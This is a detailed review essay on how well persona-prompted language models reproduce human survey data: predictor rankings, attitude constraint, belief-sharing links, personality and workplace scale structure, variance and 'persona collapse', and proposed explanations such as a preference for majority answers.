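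Simulated surveys may reproduce the ranking of predictors better than their coefficients. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) ranked respondent characteristics by how much worse a regression's predictions became when each one was removed on its own. For each model and each of three outcomes, at least seven of the ten most important predictors in the human data were also among the ten most important in the simulated data. Claude's complete rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.72 to 0.86. These rankings don't show the direction or size of each predictor's association with the outcome.

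### How much the persona contributes

The thermometer study also tested which parts of a persona were useful. Personas with only political characteristics were about as accurate as the full ones. Removing the political characteristics sharply increased the errors in ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. For most racial and religious groups, neither the political nor the other characteristics made much difference. Much of the success of simulated election surveys therefore seems to come from telling the model a person's politics and then asking about politics.

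On a broader set of questions, personas may not help at all. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared answers with and without personas for American participants in the World Values Survey. They tested two open-weight chat models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Personas did not clearly improve the match with the survey overall and often made it significantly worse. They changed little for most questions, and the match worsened mainly on a few questions and for underrepresented subgroups.

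Results from two open-weight models are limited evidence for a general conclusion, and matching people's survey answers is a different test from matching the correlations between those answers. Still, correlations across personas largely reflect how the personas change the model's answers. If those changes do not bring the answers closer to those of the people described, there is little reason to trust the resulting correlations, even if they look orderly.

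### Constraint

Political scientists have long asked whether people's opinions on different issues go together. In 1964 Philip Converse introduced the term "constraint" for how well we can predict a person's other opinions once we know one of them. If everyone who wanted lower taxes also opposed gun control and abortion, and everyone else took the opposite view on all three, constraint would be complete. Converse argued that constraint is weak in the general public and, as Bang and colleagues summarize him, concentrated among politically engaged people.

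Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured constraint in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They prompted the models with personas made of demographic traits. For both people and models, they estimated the polychoric correlation between every pair of 52 attitude questions. Polychoric correlations treat ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" as coarse readings of a continuous attitude.

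Their first measure of constraint is the share of variance explained by the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 52 answers that captures the most variation between respondents. If the questions were all unrelated, it would capture 1/52 of the variance, or 2%. If every pair correlated at 0.1, the share would be 12%, and at 0.4 it would be 41%. A high share means that one number, perhaps a position from left to right, predicts much of how a respondent answers across all the questions.

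The second measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the table of correlations. For two questions, the determinant is 1 − r², the fraction of the variance in one answer that the other does not predict. For more questions, it ranges from 0, when some answer follows exactly from the others, to 1, when no two questions correlate. The two measures can disagree. If two of the 52 questions correlated at 0.99 and the rest were unrelated, the determinant would be only 0.02, but the first component would still explain less than 4% of the variance. Using both measures helps avoid mistaking a few near-duplicate questions for a general ideology.

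On these measures, constraint was substantially higher among the simulated respondents than among the human ones. Bang and colleagues found the same for GPT-6.1-Sol. Barrie and Cerina allowed for uncertainty in the human figures by repeatedly resampling the respondents and filling in missing answers in several ways. They also tested 28 models, so their result is unlikely to be due to one unusual model, as the result of a single-model study might be.

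They then recalculated constraint after controlling for the persona traits. This removes the part of each correlation that arises because, for example, older people give more conservative answers to both questions. Constraint fell far more for the models than for people. The earlier decomposition predicts this difference when answers come from separate calls, because only the human correlations have a within-persona part that remains.

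Neither measure of constraint depends on which questions' answers are correlated, so a model could match both with the wrong pattern of opinions. To compare the patterns, Barrie and Cerina identified the dimensions along which people's answers vary in the General Social Survey and measured how much the models' answers varied along each. They varied too much along the leading dimension and lacked some of the lesser ones. A lesser dimension might separate people who are liberal on abortion but conservative on taxes from people with the reverse combination. If a simulation lacks people with these combinations, it will exaggerate the correlation between abortion and tax opinions more than it exaggerates other correlations, which distorts their order as well as their size.

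The reason the models are so constrained is less clear. People who write about politics online may be more engaged than average, so that models learn from the part of the public with the most consistent opinions. This explanation would fit Converse's argument, but the comparison of 28 models with a survey does not test it.

### Believing a claim and sharing it

The studies so far relate opinions to each other or to background characteristics. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, come closer to correlating an attitude with a behavior by studying whether people who believe a false claim are also willing to share it. They used two American surveys, on public health (486 people) and climate change (377), and a South Korean one on the politics of the pandemic (708). Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they were to share it. One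 claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

Among people, the rank correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. Belief and sharing are related, but people also share things to amuse their friends or show which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were willing to share 16% of the headlines they judged inaccurate.

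The models received detailed profiles with demographics, attitudes, media habits and personal networks. The network information came from questions about whom participants discuss things with, what those people are like and whether they know one another. The simulated answers correlated modestly with the real participants' answers, but the models systematically overstated the link between belief and sharing. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) describes the link in these simulations as almost perfect.

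Shared context cannot have caused this, because Choi and colleagues asked the models about belief and sharing in separate requests. If anything, the design favored a stronger correlation among the human participants, who answered both questions in one questionnaire, since people often adjust a later answer to fit an earlier one. Kutzner and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which ratings of life satisfaction in general and in a specific area of life correlated at 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. The models' answers were still more consistent than the human participants' answers. With separate requests, such a strong correlation is possible only if the profile and the claim together almost completely determine both answers, and in nearly the same way.

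The regressions support this reading. When Choi and colleagues predicted belief and sharing from the profiles, the profiles explained between 4% and 23% of the variance in the human answers and much more in the simulated ones, in line with the large persona shares that Suchecki and Florès found for other attitudes. In the simulated answers, attitudes and media habits, such as trust in science, also had too much weight, while personal networks had little, although they did matter among people. A researcher looking only at the simulated data would conclude that a person's friends have almost nothing to do with believing or spreading false claims. Missing a real predictor in this way is a worse error than getting the size of its effect wrong.

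Choi and colleagues suspect that the training text is responsible. They examined the reasoning some models gave with their answers and searched an open training corpus for passages relating the same concepts. They take the results as a sign that models learn a skewed picture of how misinformation works, but they present this part of the work as exploratory. It seems plausible that people write more about distrust of science as a cause of false beliefs than about who discusses what with whom.

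People who say they are willing to share something may not share it. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells synthetic respondents, point out that intentions predict behavior less well when acting on them takes effort or sacrifice. They suspect that models exaggerate this link between intention and behavior too, and would simulate people as doing what they say they will. The misinformation study is consistent with this suspicion but cannot confirm it, because both of its variables are questionnaire answers. Testing it would require a record of what the participants later posted.

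## Correlations in simulated personality and work questionnaires

Opinion surveys usually ask one question per topic, but personality and workplace questionnaires measure each trait with a scale of several questions. Researchers who simulate such a questionnaire can check whether answers within a scale correlate with one another, and whether the scales correlate with each other as they do among people.

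### What the persona reveals about the trait

In January 2024, Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory along with questionnaires on mood, aggression and creativity, 13 subscales in all. When GPT-4 answered as 150 invented characters, Cronbach's alpha reached the conventional threshold of 0.70 on every subscale, and the personality traits were related to mood and aggression roughly as expected. The main fault was that the five traits correlated too strongly with one another.

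With the 1,000 profiles of real people, only four of the 13 subscales reached an alpha of 0.70 for GPT-4 and only three for GPT-3.5. Several alphas were between 0.10 and 0.50. The researchers could not estimate the five-factor model from GPT-4's answers, most likely because the factors overlapped too much.

Both models are old, but the contrast is still informative. The real profiles listed details such as age, sex, education, occupation, income and number of children, which reveal little about whether someone is talkative or easily made nervous. The invented characters came from PersonaChat, where one description includes the lines "I sleep in late during the day. I listen to metal music." A model can infer from this that the person is not very conscientious, and that inference affects every item about laziness or thorough work, so the answers to those items correlate. The real profiles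 gave the models little basis for linking the items, and Petrov and colleagues sent each item separately, so we should expect low alphas.

Wang, Zou and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Not Yet*. They first tried personas based on demographics, job titles or celebrity names, but most models gave similar answers for all of them. They then switched to PersonaChat descriptions and to lists of adjectives such as "extremely friendly, extremely energetic".

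Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, put even more information about the trait into the persona. They had five models invent a person from a set of answers to a 24-item personality test, then retake the test as that person. The new answers largely matched the originals. But the original answers came from GPT-4o, so the result shows that the invented characters preserve information about a trait, not that they resemble people.

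### Clear components and uneven correlations

In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) had GPT-4 write 2,000 personas in batches of 20. Each persona had an age, a gender, an occupation and three short phrases. A later version of GPT-4 then completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire for each persona, along with scales for sensation seeking (an appetite for thrills), Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. To reduce noise, the researchers repeated every questionnaire ten times with the items in random order and averaged the answers.

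The ten Big Five items separated clearly into five components. Every item had a loading (a measure of how strongly it belongs to a component) of at least 0.84 on its own component and at most 0.21 on any other. However, a model only needs to recognize opposites to produce most of this structure, because the questionnaire has just two items per trait and they are close to opposites, such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable".

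The correlations between traits were a harder test. The table compares some of them with values that de Winter and colleagues took from published research on people.

| Pair | People | GPT-4's personas |
|---|---|---|
| Age and conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Age and sensation seeking | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.43 | −0.72 |
| Extraversion and narcissism | 0.31 | 0.66 |
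| Being male and neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Age and extraversion | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.21 | −0.26 |

The first four correlations have the right sign, though three are too strong. The other four would mislead a researcher, and the last one is reversed. Averaging ten answers may explain some of the excess strength, but it cannot explain the reversed sign.

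Some of the errors may come from the personas rather than the answers. One of GPT-4's personas is an introverted 54-year-old physics teacher who likes reading and gardening. If GPT-4 gives most older personas a quiet life, age and extraversion will correlate negatively however the questionnaire is answered. De Winter and colleagues generated four more sets of 2,000 personas, including one of realistic people and one of film characters, and found that the correlations depended on the set. This is a practical reason to share Suchecki and Florès's distrust of model-written personas.

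Wang and colleagues used much longer questionnaires, with 60 and 100 items, and compared three models with samples of 1,559 and 7,204 people. The models reproduced the broad patterns but did worse on individual items. Scale scores can hide such errors because answers that are too low on one item and too high on another may average to about the right value. Item-level errors matter most to people who develop questionnaires, since they have to decide which items to keep.

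### Developing a questionnaire without respondents

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of simulation. The researchers ran four studies, each with about 300 simulated and 300 real British respondents, and registered their hypotheses before generating the data. Each prompt described a person only by age, gender and, in three studies, ethnicity, then gave GPT-4o-mini the whole questionnaire. The researchers used three wordings of the prompt and averaged the three answers to each item.

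Two of the studies used existing questionnaires, one on noticing climate change in daily life and one on confidence with digital technology. For the other two, the researchers developed new questionnaires, one on shame and guilt about using AI and one on anxiety about AI. After experts screened the draft items, the researchers grouped them using only the simulated answers, before surveying real people. The grouping was therefore a prediction that GPT-4o-mini could not have copied from published results.

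The prediction fit the human answers fairly well. One common measure of fit, the CFI, compares the proposed grouping with a model in which no items are related. It is 1 for a perfect fit, and Cipriani and colleagues counted 0.90 as acceptable. The CFI was 0.963 for the shame questionnaire and 0.943 for the anxiety questionnaire. A second measure, the RMSEA, captures the remaining misfit, and their limit for it was 0.08. It was 0.080 for shame and 0.088 for anxiety, which is slightly above the limit.

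For the existing questionnaires, Cipriani and colleagues tested whether the simulated answers fit the known grouping. The answers on digital technology fit by the CFI (0.945), though again not by the RMSEA (0.091). Those on climate change fit by neither measure (CFI 0.827, RMSEA 0.100). Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the five-point answer scale or the politically charged topic might explain this failure, but they tested neither explanation. The failure is a serious problem for the method because a researcher who had piloted the climate questionnaire on GPT-4o-mini might have abandoned a structure already validated on people, and someone with a new questionnaire cannot tell in advance whether the same will happen with theirs.

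The simulated respondents did not resemble individual people. In all four studies, the variance of the simulated scores differed from that of the human scores on every subscale. In the study on digital technology, each simulated respondent had a real counterpart of the same age and gender, but their scores on the same subscale correlated at only 0.20 to 0.34. The simulated score for every skill correlated most strongly with the real score for problem solving. The simulated scores therefore seem to carry only one piece of information about the real people, probably their age. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the match could only have been close if demographics strongly predicted the scores. They recommend simulation for early piloting, but not for measuring individuals.

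Purely demographic personas worked here after failing with GPT-4, probably because GPT-4o-mini answered all items in one reply, at a temperature of 1, so later answers could depend on earlier ones. Averaging three replies does not remove this effect, because it cuts both the random variance of each item and the random covariance of each pair to a third, so the correlation between the random parts stays the same.

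The two studies also used different models and questionnaires, so they do not establish whether this explanation is right. If it is, the structure comes mainly from how the model relates the items to one another, and hardly at all from differences between the simulated people. That may be enough to identify an item that does not belong in its scale.

### The Lithuanian audit

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked how much else a simulated sample gets right. Their human data come from 263 employees who, in spring 2020, answered 68 items on attitudes to change, engagement with change, engagement with work, and performance at work. They had 37 models answer as 100 of these employees, with all the items in one request. The personas contained demographic and job details, plus two ratings from 1 to 10 of how much was changing at the person's workplace and how relevant the changes were to them.

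They combined five marks into a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

score = 0.25 × distribution + 0.25 × correlation + 0.20 × reliability + 0.20 × mediation + 0.10 × group differences

The distribution mark falls as the simulated answers to each item diverge from the human ones. The correlation mark is based on how well the 2,278 simulated correlations between pairs of items correlate with the corresponding human values, so it does not penalize uniform exaggeration. The reliability mark is 1 minus the difference between the simulated and human alphas on the scale for attitudes to change. The mark for group differences depends on how often differences between groups, such as managers and other staff, have the right sign, and on whether their average size is right.

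Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third. In this case, employees who welcome change may be more engaged with their work, and engaged employees may perform better. Among the 263 people, engagement rose by 0.42 standard deviations for each standard deviation in attitudes. Performance rose by 0.39 for each standard deviation in engagement, with attitudes held constant. The indirect effect is the product, 0.42 × 0.39 = 0.16, and the mark measures how close a model comes to it. (The data are from a single survey, so they cannot show that the effects are causal.)

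For comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. It uses only how often people chose each answer to each item and how strongly the items correlate. To create a respondent, it draws 68 normally distributed random numbers with those correlations, converts each into a percentile, and picks the answer at that percentile. For example, if 30% of people answered 1 or 2 and another 20% answered 3, a number at the 35th percentile becomes a 3. They fitted the copula to the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate.

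| Source of the answers | Score | Distribution | Correlation | Reliability | Mediation | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 employees themselves | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The best of 37 language models did no better than the copula, which does not use the wording of the questions. The comparison somewhat favors the copula because the benchmark was all 263 employees, including the 163 whose data the copula was fitted to. A researcher with a new questionnaire would have no data to fit a copula to.

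But the comparison also makes MiniMax M3 look better than it is, because its score depends on the mediation mark. The employees' own answers earned only 0.71 on mediation, since 100 people are too few to estimate an indirect effect precisely. MiniMax M3 scored higher than that, probably by luck. Without this mark, and with the other weights rescaled, the employees score 0.93, the copula 0.85 and MiniMax M3 0.77. With weights that favor mediation and group differences, however, the best model beats the copula by 0.80 to 0.70.

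Even high-scoring models gave answers that did not look human. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained simple classifiers to tell real respondents from simulated ones. Given one of each, the classifiers would pick out the simulated one about 99% of the time for the typical model and 98% for MiniMax M3. They could not tell the copula's simulated respondents from real ones. The models may be easy to detect partly because they make little use of the ends of the answer scale. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers across all the items averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people.

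### How one detail takes over

An item about disliking change shows where some of the excess correlation may come from. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 models answer it 20 times for each of 30 employees. A persona's average answer had almost no correlation with the employee's own answer (0.05), but it correlated at −0.72 with the employee's rating of how relevant the changes at work were. Among all 263 people, that correlation was −0.14. The models treated people who found the changes irrelevant as disliking change.

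If the same rating determines a model's answers to many items about change, those items will correlate strongly even when they are supposed to measure different things. The audit found this kind of overlap by comparing how strongly items correlate across two subscales with how strongly they correlate within them. By the usual threshold, a ratio of 0.85, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales (33%) were hard to tell apart among people, compared with 67% of pairs in the average model.

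Inflated correlations distort a mediation analysis even more, because the indirect effect is the product of two steps, and doubling the strength of both steps quadruples it. The models' median indirect effect was 0.42, compared with 0.16 among people, although 36 of the 37 had the right sign.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects that were not significantly different from zero among people. Four were significant when the researchers pooled the answers of all the models. They call these four effects fabricated, which is a little too strong. All seven simulated effects had the same sign as the human estimates and were larger, and a small real effect can easily fail to reach significance with only 263 people. The models may be exaggerating weak relationships more than inventing new ones, but the result is equally misleading for a researcher looking for new pathways.

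Simulated data also made predictions worse. The researchers used each model's simulated employees to fit a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees whom they had set aside. R², the share of the variance in performance that a regression predicts, averaged −0.14 for these regressions, compared with 0.28 for one fitted to other real employees. A negative value means that guessing the average for everybody would have been more accurate.

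A simplified case with one predictor shows how this can happen. Suppose both variables have a standard deviation of 1 among people, β is the correct slope, b is the slope learned from the simulation, and δ is the error in the predicted average. Then

R² = β² − (b − β)² − δ²

An R² of 0.28 corresponds to a β of 0.53. If the simulation doubles the slope, R² falls to zero, even though the relationship has the right sign. If the slope is correct but the predicted average is off by 0.65 standard deviations, R² is −0.14.

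Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, matched the human value of 0.28. The similarity score was a poor predictor of which models would do so. MiniMax M3 ranked first overall but had an R² of −0.24.

### What a correct factor structure leaves open

These results are compatible with those of Cipriani and colleagues, because a factor structure depends mostly on which correlations are stronger than others. All 37 models in the audit reproduced this ordering, with items correlating more strongly within a subscale than between subscales, and more strongly within a questionnaire than between questionnaires. All these correlations can be too strong without changing how the items group.

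The stricter tests that Cipriani and colleagues used have the same gap. For both new questionnaires, they found that each item was related to its underlying trait in nearly the same way among simulated and real respondents. Such tests usually let the variances of the traits, and the correlations between them, differ freely between the two groups. A simulated sample could therefore pass even if its correlation between shame and guilt were far too strong. When they also required the two groups to have equal item variance left unexplained by the traits, the fit became far worse.

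Even the grouping can look better than it is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how similar the models' factors were to the human ones with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the loadings are proportional. For work engagement, it averaged 0.86. But it was still 0.76 when they shuffled the item labels so that any agreement was due to chance, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. This is probably because the engagement items are all closely related, so their loadings are similar and shuffling them changes little. For work performance, the average was 0.83 and the chance level only 0.37, so the models had clearly recovered some of the human factor structure.

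This limits what researchers can decide from a pilot with simulated respondents. The pilot may well reveal that an item about guilt has ended up in the scale for shame, but researchers would need real respondents to find out whether shame and guilt are different enough to need two scales, because that depends on the size of the correlation between them. In the human data of Cipriani and colleagues, the shame and guilt factors correlated at 0.63, and the guilt and impostor factors at 0.79. A model that inflates correlations could make such traits look like one.

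## How much simulated people differ from one another

Simulated people can be too alike in three ways. The answers to a question may have too little total variance. Answers may vary too little among people with the same profile, even if they differ a lot between profiles. Or answers across a whole questionnaire may vary along too few dimensions, so that a few of a person's answers are enough to predict the rest too accurately.

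Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group answer yes to a question. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from the gap between the groups and 0.24 from differences within them. If a model has everyone in the first group answer yes and everyone in the second answer no, the total variance is still 0.25, so checking it would not reveal that the differences within each group have disappeared.

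To tell whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, researchers need to know how much real people with a given profile differ. The most useful studies therefore build each persona from one real person and compare the two.

### The European comparison

Suchecki and Florès did this with their 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They used the 31 persona lines to predict each of the 15 answers, with the same regression for the real people and for both models, and tested the predictions on respondents whom they had left out when fitting it. To put the results on one scale, they expressed the explained variance in units of human variance:

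explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

The table gives the averages over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Residual | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
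| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Gemini's total variance is only 13% below the human level, but its residual variance is 68% below. For GPT-5-mini, the shortfalls are 38% and 82%. In both models, the persona produces more than twice as much variation as it does among people.

The averages combine very different results for individual questions. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the variance between personas alone was 1.22 times the total human variance for both models. The corresponding figure for people was 0.23. The models' answers varied far less on interest in politics, where Gemini chose "Quite interested" for 80% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, while 33% of people chose it. One in five people said they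 were not interested at all, compared with one in a thousand simulated respondents.

The number of effective dimensions is a participation ratio. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which measure how much variance lies along each principal component:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For two questions with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, so the ratio is 2 / (1 + r²). The ratio is 2 if the questions are uncorrelated, 1.6 if they correlate at 0.5, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For 15 questions, it can range from 1 to 15.

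Low residual variance can reduce this ratio, but low total variance alone cannot, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the answers. If we added unrelated random differences to GPT-5-mini's answers until their residual variance matched the human 0.808, the total variance would rise from 0.615 to 1.276, and the typical correlation would fall from 0.36 to about 0.17, slightly below the human 0.20. The same calculation for Gemini gives a typical correlation of 0.23. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different questions, but it suggests that the models lack dimensions mostly because they lack residual variation. Suchecki and Florès offer another explanation, that the models rely on the same few personal values for many questions. This may well contribute, but it does not seem necessary to explain the missing dimensions.

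### Typical answers and individual ones

The simulated answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the people the personas were based on. A regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44 with the same 31 lines, so the models used only part of the available information. The models did better at matching that regression's typical answer for each profile.

These figures are consistent with one another. If a model's answers correlate with the typical answer at 0.59, and real people's answers correlate with it at 0.44, the model's answers should correlate with individuals' answers at roughly 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26. Even a model that tracked the typical answer perfectly would correlate with individuals at only 0.44.

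Coming closer to the typical answer than real people do is a modest achievement, because a real answer includes a large individual deviation and nearly any consistent rule would come closer. The average squared distance from the typical answer was 0.81 for people, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-5-mini. The models came clearly closer than people (0.59 and 0.43) only after Suchecki and Florès removed each model's average error on each question, which was typically about half a human standard deviation. Giving everybody the human average would score about 0.2, better than either model even after that correction.

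They also tested whether repeated sampling could supply the missing residual. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for each of 1,000 personas, at a temperature of 1. All three answers were the same in 58% of cases. The variance between runs was 0.098 in human units, or 12% of the human residual.

This variation is small even as a substitute for human inconsistency. It is about a quarter of the noise that Ahn and colleagues estimated in people's answers to another survey, and it adds none of the stable differences between people.

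### Removing lines from the persona

Suchecki and Florès compare the models to a judge assessing a stranger from a few cues. They take the comparison from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model separates how informative a cue is from how much weight the judge gives it. Here, the human answers show how informative each persona line is, and the simulated answers show how much weight the models give it.

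To measure both, they divided the explained variance among the 31 lines using Shapley values. A line's Shapley value is the average increase in R² from adding it to the regression, across many different orders of adding the lines. Country accounted for 32% of the explained variance among people, but only 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini. The 21 personal values accounted for 37% among people, 53% for Gemini and 70% for GPT-5-mini.

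The models gave the most weight to persona lines that resemble the question. On a question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, for example, the line about caring for nature accounted for 25% of the explained variance in people's answers, 54% in Gemini's and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. Country predicted people's answers better than caring for nature did, although the question's wording doesn't suggest a link to country.

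In another experiment, Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer for 1,000 personas without the information in the three most influential lines for each question. They deleted the lines in one version and replaced their values with "not recorded" in the other, to check whether shortening the prompt itself affected the answers. The two versions gave similar results. With the lines deleted, the variance explained by the persona fell from 0.427 to 0.230, and the share of answers in the most common category rose from 45% to 55%.

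How much people's answers vary doesn't depend on how much a researcher writes down about them. If a persona omits a person's health, any differences due to health move into the residual, and the total variance stays the same. The same would be true of a model that sampled from everyone who fits the description. But when personas included less information, GPT-5-mini's total variance fell by 30%, from 0.613 to 0.428, as we would expect from a model that gives its best guess for each profile.

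GPT-5-mini also relied more on the remaining 28 lines, which explained 0.184 of the variance when it had the full persona and 0.230 when it had only those lines. This increase offset about 19% of the loss. In an earlier test that removed only the most influential line, the second most influential line took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

The comparison with a judge is useful, but "a few cues" is misleading. By one measure, the explained variance was spread over the equivalent of six lines for people, eight for Gemini and seven for GPT-5-mini. The models use at least as many lines as people do, but weight them differently. Some of the weight on values may come from the prompt, which always placed them last, just before the question. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order, and they ran the deletion experiment only on GPT-5-mini.

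### Longer descriptions of each person

If the models weight personal values so heavily, richer psychological information might make simulated people differ more from one another. *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) tested this with 177 people who had completed a questionnaire covering 91 psychological constructs. GPT-4o answered as each person, first given only their demographics and then also their Big Five scores.

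The personality scores greatly reduced the shortfall in variance but only modestly improved the correlations between people and their personas. Describing a persona as very neurotic will push many of its answers towards the end of the scale, whether or not the real person would answer so extremely.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model far more information about each person. They invited participants in Twin-2K-500, the American survey that Ahn and colleagues used, to take part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes in total, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. To create each participant's digital twin, they prompted GPT-4.1 with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

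The twins' answers correlated with the real participants' answers at 0.197 on average. Personas with only 14 demographic facts reached 0.145. With no persona, the correlation was still 0.080, because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Peng and colleagues also measured how close each twin came to its original, as 1 minus the average difference between their answers as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 0.748, demographic personas 0.746, GPT-4.1 without a persona 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The 500 answers helped the twins rank people but brought them hardly any closer than demographic personas to what each person said. For example, if one person answers 2 and another 4, demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while the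 twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins rank the two people correctly.

The weak correlations are not entirely due to GPT-4.1, because five hundred survey answers evidently do little to predict how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning method on the same descriptions, separately for each outcome, using real answers to that outcome from up to 650 participants. Its predictions for other participants still correlated with their actual answers at less than 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did about as well as this method when it was trained on 180 participants.

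Digital twins can be used to predict individuals' answers or to simulate a sample, but the two uses require different amounts of variance. If a description allows a correlation of at most 0.29 between predicted and actual answers, it can explain at most about 8% of the variance. The best predictions would then have only about 8% of the human variance, whereas a realistic sample needs all of it. Low variance is therefore a fault in a simulated sample but not necessarily in predictions about individuals.

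### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "persona collapse" for when personas that should behave differently give similar answers. They had eight models complete the Big Five Inventory as 1,144 invented characters, each with 26 attributes, and compared the characters as a group with 2,058 participants in Twin-2K-500.

One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real respondents who have at least one simulated respondent inside a neighborhood that extends to their nearest human neighbors. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Another measure estimates the number of dimensions from how the distances to a respondent's nearest neighbors grow. The estimate was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the models, which is in the same direction as the European results.

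The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, had 22.3 dimensions but the lowest coverage, and it followed the assigned personality traits poorly. Having many dimensions doesn't prove realism, because random answers also have many dimensions.

The models that followed the assigned traits best also exaggerated the differences between characters with high and low levels of a trait. For Qwen3-32B, these two groups differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, when psychologists would already call a difference of 2 huge. Xiao and colleagues describe this as polarization, but much of it must come from too little variation among characters with the same trait level. Two averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, so a gap of 13.7 standard deviations means that scores within each group typically varied by less than 0.3 points. The descriptions may be partly responsible, because they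 give each trait only as low, neutral or high, while real people vary more finely.

### Proposed causes

Persona collapse is a name for the pattern and does not explain it. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, propose that models favor the most common answer because training rewards accuracy. Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that it matches a random member of the group is

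U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁

where p₁ is the share holding the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum by always giving that opinion. If the group is split 60 to 40, copying the split gives a match 52% of the time, and always giving the majority answer gives one 60% of the time.

This proof depends on what training rewards. A model learning from text is usually scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If people split 60% to 40% between two answers, the average score is best when the model's probabilities are also 60% and 40%, and a model that gives the minority answer no probability gets an infinitely bad score whenever that answer occurs. The proof therefore applies better to later stages of training, which reward single good answers.

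Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three Llama models with American survey questions on abortion and immigration, using 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. A model that copied each group's real distribution of answers would match a random member 44% of the time on abortion and 45% on immigration, while one that always gave the group's most common answer would match 56% and 59% of the time. GPT-4 scored 49% and 55%, which is consistent with a preference for common answers. But Li and colleagues did not change how any model was trained, so they could only infer the cause. In the European data, the most common human answer on politics was "hardly interested", but both models preferred "quite interested", which does not easily fit this explanation. Li and colleagues could reply that a model favors whichever answer looks most common in its training text, but this would make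 the hypothesis harder to refute.

If this explanation is right, it could account for Gemini's high persona variance as well as the missing residual. A model that gave the correct average answer for each profile would have a persona variance of about 0.19, the same as people, whereas Gemini's is 0.617. Favoring the majority answer can produce this excess, as in the example of the two groups, where it turned a gap of 20 percentage points into complete disagreement. But where most profiles share the same majority answer, it would make nearly everyone agree.

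The same example shows why stereotypes are hard to identify as a separate cause. The model had exact information about how many people in each group said yes, but its answers still looked like a crude stereotype. Peng and colleagues infer stereotyping because the twins' answers were closer to the demographic personas' answers (an average difference of 0.132 of the scale) than to real people's (0.252). This is weak evidence, because the twins and the demographic personas came from the same model and shared the same 14 facts.

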